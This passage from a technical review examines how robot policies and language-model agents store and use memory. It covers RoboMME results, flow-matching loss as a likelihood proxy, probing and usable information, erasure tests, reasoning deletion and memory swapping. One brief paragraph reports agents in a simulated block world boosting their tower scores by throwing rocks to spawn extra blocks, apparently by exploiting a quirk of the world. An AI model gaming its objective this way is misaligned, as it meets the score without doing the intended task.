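The first stage samples frames by a fixed rule. The demonstrations last 481 steps on average, so by the end of one the sampled frames are about 15 steps apart. By the data processing inequality, the memory cannot contain any information about an event visible only between those frames.

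### Results in simulation and on a real robot

*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory. They fall into four suites: counting events, tracking hidden objects (Permanence), identifying an object from an earlier cue (Reference) and imitating a demonstrated motion. Yu and colleagues added each type of memory to the same robot policy, π0.5, which turns images and an instruction into movements. They gave each method 64 tokens of memory and evaluated it in nine runs of 800 episodes. The table gives success rates in percent.

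| Memory | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| TokenDrop (patches that changed most) | 27.5 | 17.1 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| FrameSamp (evenly spaced frames) | 52.7 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| HAMLET (learned summary vectors) | 60.0 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 32.2 |
| D&R | 61.2 | 26.8 | 28.5 | 37.8 | 38.6 |

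D&R leads in every suite, but almost three quarters of its 6.4-point lead over HAMLET, the best of the compressed memories, comes from two tasks. In both, the robot has to retrace a path it has seen in a video, so exact positions matter. HAMLET does better at pressing a button when a moving cube has reached its target a given number of times (39% against 31%), perhaps because a summary updated at every step can keep a running count.

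D&R's lead over FrameSamp also depends on the token budget. With 256 tokens, D&R reached 50.1% and FrameSamp 42.9%. With 512 tokens, D&R fell to 46.4%, less than two points above FrameSamp.

On a real robot arm, D&R succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, FrameSamp in 22 and the policy without memory in 3. When asked to copy a drawn pattern, the policy without memory failed in nine of ten trials, and in eight of those it started with the same leftward move whatever the video had shown. These trials used much larger memories, with D&R selecting 1,024 tokens from a pool of 2,048. This takes only one selection, so the trials don't test the recursion.

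### Information and success

Yu and colleagues don't estimate $I(A_t;M_t\mid O_t)$. They report success rates, computing requirements and pictures of the patches that the memory keeps. In one episode of the cube-moving task, 35 of the 64 patches came from the video, including the grasp shown more than 300 steps earlier. This suggests that the selector finds relevant facts, but it doesn't measure how much information they carry.

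On the real robot, D&R led to 13 more successes than FrameSamp, which kept 2,048 tokens. If FrameSamp sampled frames as it did in simulation, D&R started with those same tokens and dropped half, so its memory could not have contained more information about the action. It seems more likely that the policy found the relevant tokens more easily among fewer others. In terms of the bound, selection would then have reduced the decoder's error without adding information.

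Other results also show a difference between success and information. Adding candidates or room cannot lower the maximum information a memory could keep, but adding the instruction's text to the candidates lowered average success from 36.9% to 30.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop at 512 tokens to unfinished training.

They also excluded past actions from the candidates. A robot's last action usually predicts its next one well, so storing it would raise $I(A_t;M_t\mid O_t)$, but the policy might then learn just to repeat past actions. So the memory that maximises the stated objective is not always the one a designer wants.

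In one ablation, adding a loss for predicting future observations did not improve D&R, which supports the theory that the memory needs only what informs the action.

Success also depends on dexterity. On a task of inserting a peg into a box, no method in the 64-token comparison exceeded 3.3% success. In a recorded attempt, D&R's robot picked the correct end of the peg and the correct side of the box but failed to insert it. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026), a planner built on the language model Astra completed 79.1% of all episodes but only 18% of the peg insertions.

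In *LTM*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a policy, also built on π0.5, that stores a short code for the change between each pair of consecutive observations. Training on ten times as many demonstrations raised its success rate on RoboMME from 57.7% to 87.5%. A frozen encoder computes the codes, so the memory's contents stayed the same and only the policy's ability to use them improved.

D&R's 38.6% is the best result only within its own 64-token comparison. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached 88.3% by giving the policy its sampled video history without any selection. A minute of video takes about 5,600 tokens, which modern models can read directly. Versions of the same model that retrieved eight frames, compressed the history or updated a recurrent state reached between 20.6% and 31.5%. This fits the identity, since a memory that keeps the whole past discards nothing.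 However, these policies also learned from written descriptions of each subtask.

At the other extreme, *ReflexMem* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.9% with a short written record of counts, object locations and completed steps, helped on nine tasks by programmed motion routines. Such a record may hold only a few bits. Memory matters at few steps, so averaging the action loss over all steps gives those few little weight. When fine-tuning a policy, *ReflexMem* therefore samples transitions between subtasks more often, because the same observation must lead to different actions there.

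### Flow matching and the missing likelihood

The decoder bound requires the probability that the policy gives to each demonstrated action, which π0.5 doesn't compute. It generates a sequence of 20 actions by starting from random noise and following a learned velocity towards a plausible movement. Flow matching trains the network to predict that velocity by mixing a demonstrated action with noise and penalising the squared error in the predicted direction from one to the other.

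Yu and colleagues call this loss "the variational lower bound" when describing the selector's training, although they also caution that it is not a bound. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) treats it as a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *DEFLECT* (2026) uses it as a likelihood score but notes that the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood depends on the model's parameters. A fall in the loss could then reflect a change in the gap.

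*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (Han, Sun and Lin, 2026) shows that the negative log-likelihood exactly equals the flow-matching loss plus a constant and leftover terms that generally don't vanish, even for a perfectly trained model. In tests on 32-dimensional data, the loss missed the true negative log-likelihood by 19.4 nats on average. A sequence of 20 robot actions has 160 dimensions, and the fact to be remembered may carry only a bit or two of information.

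The ordinary loss also depends on the size of the movement. Suppose a remembered sign determines whether a robot moves a distance $d$ to the left or to the right. The memory supplies 1 bit whatever the distance. But if all noise levels count equally, a perfect memory lowers the best achievable loss by an amount proportional to $d$. Training on this loss therefore favours facts that lead to large movements over equally informative facts that lead to small ones.

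Han and colleagues' result also suggests a way to measure the information. Let $t$ be the share of noise in the mixture, from 0 for the clean action to 1 for pure noise. If the loss weights each noise level by $(1-t)/t$, the main leftover term vanishes for a perfectly trained model. One could train two policies with this weighting, one with memory and one without, and the difference between their losses would be $I(A_t;M_t\mid O_t)$ in nats. With imperfect policies, the difference could be too high or too low. In Han and colleagues' 32-dimensional test, the weighting reduced the average error to 3.0 nats, which is still more than the 1.1 nats needed to tell the three ways of moving the cube apart.

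## Probing and deletion tests of what agents use

A success rate depends on everything an agent does, so it can't show whether the memory holds a particular fact or whether the agent acts on it. Researchers test whether the memory holds the fact by training a probe, a small model that predicts the fact from the memory state. They test whether the agent acts on the fact by changing the memory and watching what the agent does.

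### From a probe's loss to bits

A probe is a decoder, so the decoder bound applies to it. The memory state holds at least $H(C)-L$ bits about a fact $C$, where $L$ is the probe's average log loss on new episodes.

Suppose we test a probe for the maze sign on 1,000 new episodes. In 800 of them it gives 99% to one direction and is right in 792. In the other 200 it gives 60% to one direction and is right in 120. Its average loss is

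$$0.8\times 0.081+0.2\times 0.971=0.26\text{ bits},$$

and the sign has an entropy of 1 bit, so the memory state holds at least 0.74 bits about it.

Many studies report only accuracy, which is 91.2% here. For a binary fact with equally likely values, an accuracy of $a$ guarantees at least $1-h(a)$ bits of mutual information, where $h(a)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $a$. Here that is 0.57 bits, a figure that doesn't account for the difference between the probe's confident and hesitant answers. Accuracy is more misleading if the values aren't equally likely. If the sign points up nine times in ten, a probe that always answers "up" is 90% accurate, but its best possible loss equals the sign's entropy of 0.469 bits, so the bound is zero.

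Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, probed an agent in the Endless T-Maze, where every corridor starts with a new sign. The agent has an LSTM and a separate memory of ten slots. A linear probe read the new sign from the slots with an accuracy of 0.52 just before the agent wrote to them and 0.99 just after. These accuracies imply that the slots held at least 0.001 and 0.92 bits of information about the sign, respectively. The low accuracy before the write is a useful check on the probe, since the slots could not yet contain a sign the agent had only just seen.

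Researchers often prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues for using the probe with the lowest loss, however complex, because every probe gives a valid lower bound on mutual information and that one gives the tightest. But the paper also shows that the result may mean little. The language model BERT turns each word in a sentence into a vector, and different sentences almost certainly give different vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Similarly, if a recurrent network maps every history to a different hidden state, the hidden state contains all the information in the history, even before training.

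### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the decoder on purpose. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure how much the memory state helps the best predictor in that family:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(M_t\to C)=\min_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}[-\log q(C)]-\min_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}[-\log q(C\mid M_t)].$$

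Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose two hidden units are each +1 or −1 at random, but their product is always +1 when the sign pointed up and −1 when it pointed down. The hidden state holds 1 bit about the sign. Each unit alone is independent of the sign, and no linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A later layer that multiplies the two units raises this to 1 bit, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality.

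Usable information measures whether a particular kind of reader, $\mathcal{V}$, could recover the fact from the memory, whereas mutual information allows any reader. A natural choice for $\mathcal{V}$ is the kind of layer that turns the agent's memory into an action. A positive result doesn't show that the agent's own layer uses the fact.

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information because the error shrinks predictably with the number of samples, provided the family of predictors is not too rich and its log probabilities are bounded. But it isn't always a lower bound on mutual information. In the robot gripper example, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information with Gaussian predictors is 6.6 bits. For a binary fact, usable information can't exceed mutual information as long as the family can output the fact's true overall frequency.

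### Erasing a fact from the memory

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use by removing a property from a network's activations and measuring the change in behaviour. If a linear probe reads the fact along a direction $w$, the simplest removal is to project the memory state onto the space perpendicular to it:

$$\tilde m=m-\frac{w^\top m}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

The probe then gives the same output in every episode. In tests on language models, a property that a probe could predict well was not necessarily one that the model used to predict words.

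Erasure can remove too little. In the example with two hidden units, a linear probe finds no direction, so linear erasure leaves the whole bit in place. Erasure can also remove too much, because other information may lie along the same directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared an older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, the older method hurt the model's performance on its main task more when it removed random directions than when it removed the targeted ones. This didn't happen with the other two methods. An erasure experiment therefore needs a comparison with random directions.

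Text memories are easier to edit. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents in a simulated world of blocks kept notes in files. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, and the world started with enough blocks for two. Almost all of the 13 agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on three other goals did not change, so the edit probably didn't just damage the files. Because the researchers edited only one agent's files, the test doesn't show how much the other agents depended on their notes.

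### Deleting a language-model agent's reasoning

A language-model agent's input usually contains its past reasoning, its actions and their results, along with any summaries it has written. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted most of the reasoning and kept everything else. After each step, a second language model scored each block of reasoning by how predictable its words were, and the system removed the most predictable 80% of blocks.

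On 260 tasks, average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read 25.5% fewer input tokens. The gain came entirely from the 60 security tasks, where reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. On the other 200 coding, office and web tasks, reward fell by 0.044 on average. Choosing predictable blocks may not have caused the gain, because on a fixed set of 80 tasks, deleting a random 5% of reasoning tokens raised reward from 0.627 to 0.680, and deleting 40% raised it to 0.676.

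Wang and colleagues also asked whether they could predict when old reasoning would matter again. At 265 points in 31 tasks, they recorded whether the agent later worked something out again, reasoned further or changed its plan. A linear probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.844, which is the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.76. If it was equally accurate on positive and negative cases, its yes-or-no answers gave only about 0.2 of a possible 0.98 bits of information about the outcome.

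DeepSeek V4 Flash did the tasks, but the probe read the activations of a different model, a frozen Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, which received the text available at each point. The result shows that this text contains clues to the agent's later behaviour, but not that the agent's own activations encode them.

The researchers then sorted the 265 points by where the agent's conclusions were. When at least one conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later re-derived, reasoned further or replanned in 67.3% of cases. When all its conclusions were already in code, files or tool outputs, it did so in 36.2%. Harder tasks could raise the first figure, and comparing points within the same task narrows the difference to 19.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 37.

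Controlled deletions give stronger evidence of what agents use. At one fixed point in an office task, deleting only the agent's latest reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.760, and deleting all its reasoning lowered the score to 0.675. In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, but the agent then wrote 2.5 times as much new reasoning.

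If a deletion has no effect, the agent may never have used the information, or it may have had another copy. Shchendrigin and colleagues found two copies in a T-maze where symbols along the corridor can reverse the meaning of the sign. A probe recovered the original sign with an accuracy of 0.85 from the slots and 0.98 from the LSTM's state. When they blocked the agent from reading the slots, its success rate fell from 1.0 to 0.72, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

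### Replacing one memory with another

Erasure tests whether information matters to behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, contrasts it with patching, which inserts activations from a different input and tests whether they are enough to produce the corresponding behaviour. If patching changes an agent's memory from "up" to "down" and the agent then turns down, the memory controls the turn.

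Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, decoded a remembered variable and edited it. His agents, recurrent networks with 128 units, see a sequence of symbols that moves a hidden machine between a few states. One machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. The agent is never shown the state but can work it out from the symbols.

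Allchin trained linear probes to read the state from the network. He then shifted the activations along the direction for a different state and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one the machine's rules predict. In seven agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the state, the action changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. Shifts of the same size in a random direction produced the predicted change in 0% to 21% of cases.

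Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results. In a task where the sequence has to end in 101, the state was easy to decode, but the agents earned much less than the best possible reward. Across five training runs, edits had the predicted effect in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits in random directions. In two of the runs, the edits did no better than random ones, so those agents apparently did not use the state in the form the probe found.

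In *T4CT*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2026) swapped whole memories on a real robot. The robot sees a red cube, which a cup then covers, and has to pick the cube of the same colour from several. While the red cube was hidden, the researchers replaced the robot's memory with one from an episode that had shown another colour. A policy trained with flow matching alone followed the new memory in 2 of 9 runs and otherwise kept reaching towards red. Since every run began with red, a fixed preference for red would produce the same result.

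Training with the flow-matching loss does little to teach such a policy to use its memory, because the noisy copy of the demonstrated action that the network receives often reveals the right choice. In a simulated version with five cubes, a copy that was half noise identified the target 81% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The current observation also reveals the choice once the arm starts to move. A probe on the images and the robot's joint positions was at chance when the cubes appeared and 97% accurate two frames later. Na and colleagues therefore added a second network that predicts the action from only the memory and the observation, and started the flow from its prediction. With this change, the robot followed the swapped memory in all 9 runs.

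### Stored, used and used correctly

A fact can be in the memory state or not, and it can affect the action or not, which gives four combinations. The table shows the results ideal tests would produce.

| Stored in memory? | Affects the action? | Example | Probe on the memory | Swapping the memory | Rerunning with a different fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Na and colleagues' improved robot | finds the fact | changes the action | changes the action |
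| Yes | No | Allchin's agents in two of five runs (apparently) | finds the fact | no effect | no effect |
| No | Yes | a maze agent that walks along the upper wall if the sign pointed up | finds nothing | no effect | changes the action |
| No | No | Allchin's barcode agents | finds nothing | no effect | no effect |

The barcode agents had to track a running checksum with 20 possible states. A linear probe did only 3 percentage points better than always guessing the most common state, and a nonlinear probe also stayed at chance. The same network learned the states perfectly when Allchin trained it to predict them directly, so it had enough capacity. A low probe score alone would have been weaker evidence, because the probe might have been too simple.

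Recurrent agents that hold information about variables irrelevant to their reward probably belong in the second row, though a probe alone can't confirm this. Swapping memories isn't enough either, because that test misses the wall-following agent. An estimate of memory use would also be zero for that agent if it can see which wall it is next to.

A policy's action can change with its memory and still be wrong. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested a robot policy that takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it. They built 64 pairs of histories that differ in the original tray but end with exactly the same images, joint positions and instruction, and ran the policy on both with the same random seeds. The action changed in every pair, but the policy chose the correct tray from both memories with every seed in only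 20 pairs. The policy had completed all 20 ordinary episodes of the task and was right on average in the test, so neither measure would have revealed the unreliable pairs.

In another task, which involved swapping two blocks, every pair of memories led to different movements but the same choice of tray. An estimate of memory use based on the raw movements could be large, but one based on the choice of tray is zero. A lower bound computed from the choice of tray is still valid for the whole movement, and it counts only the information that affects the decision.
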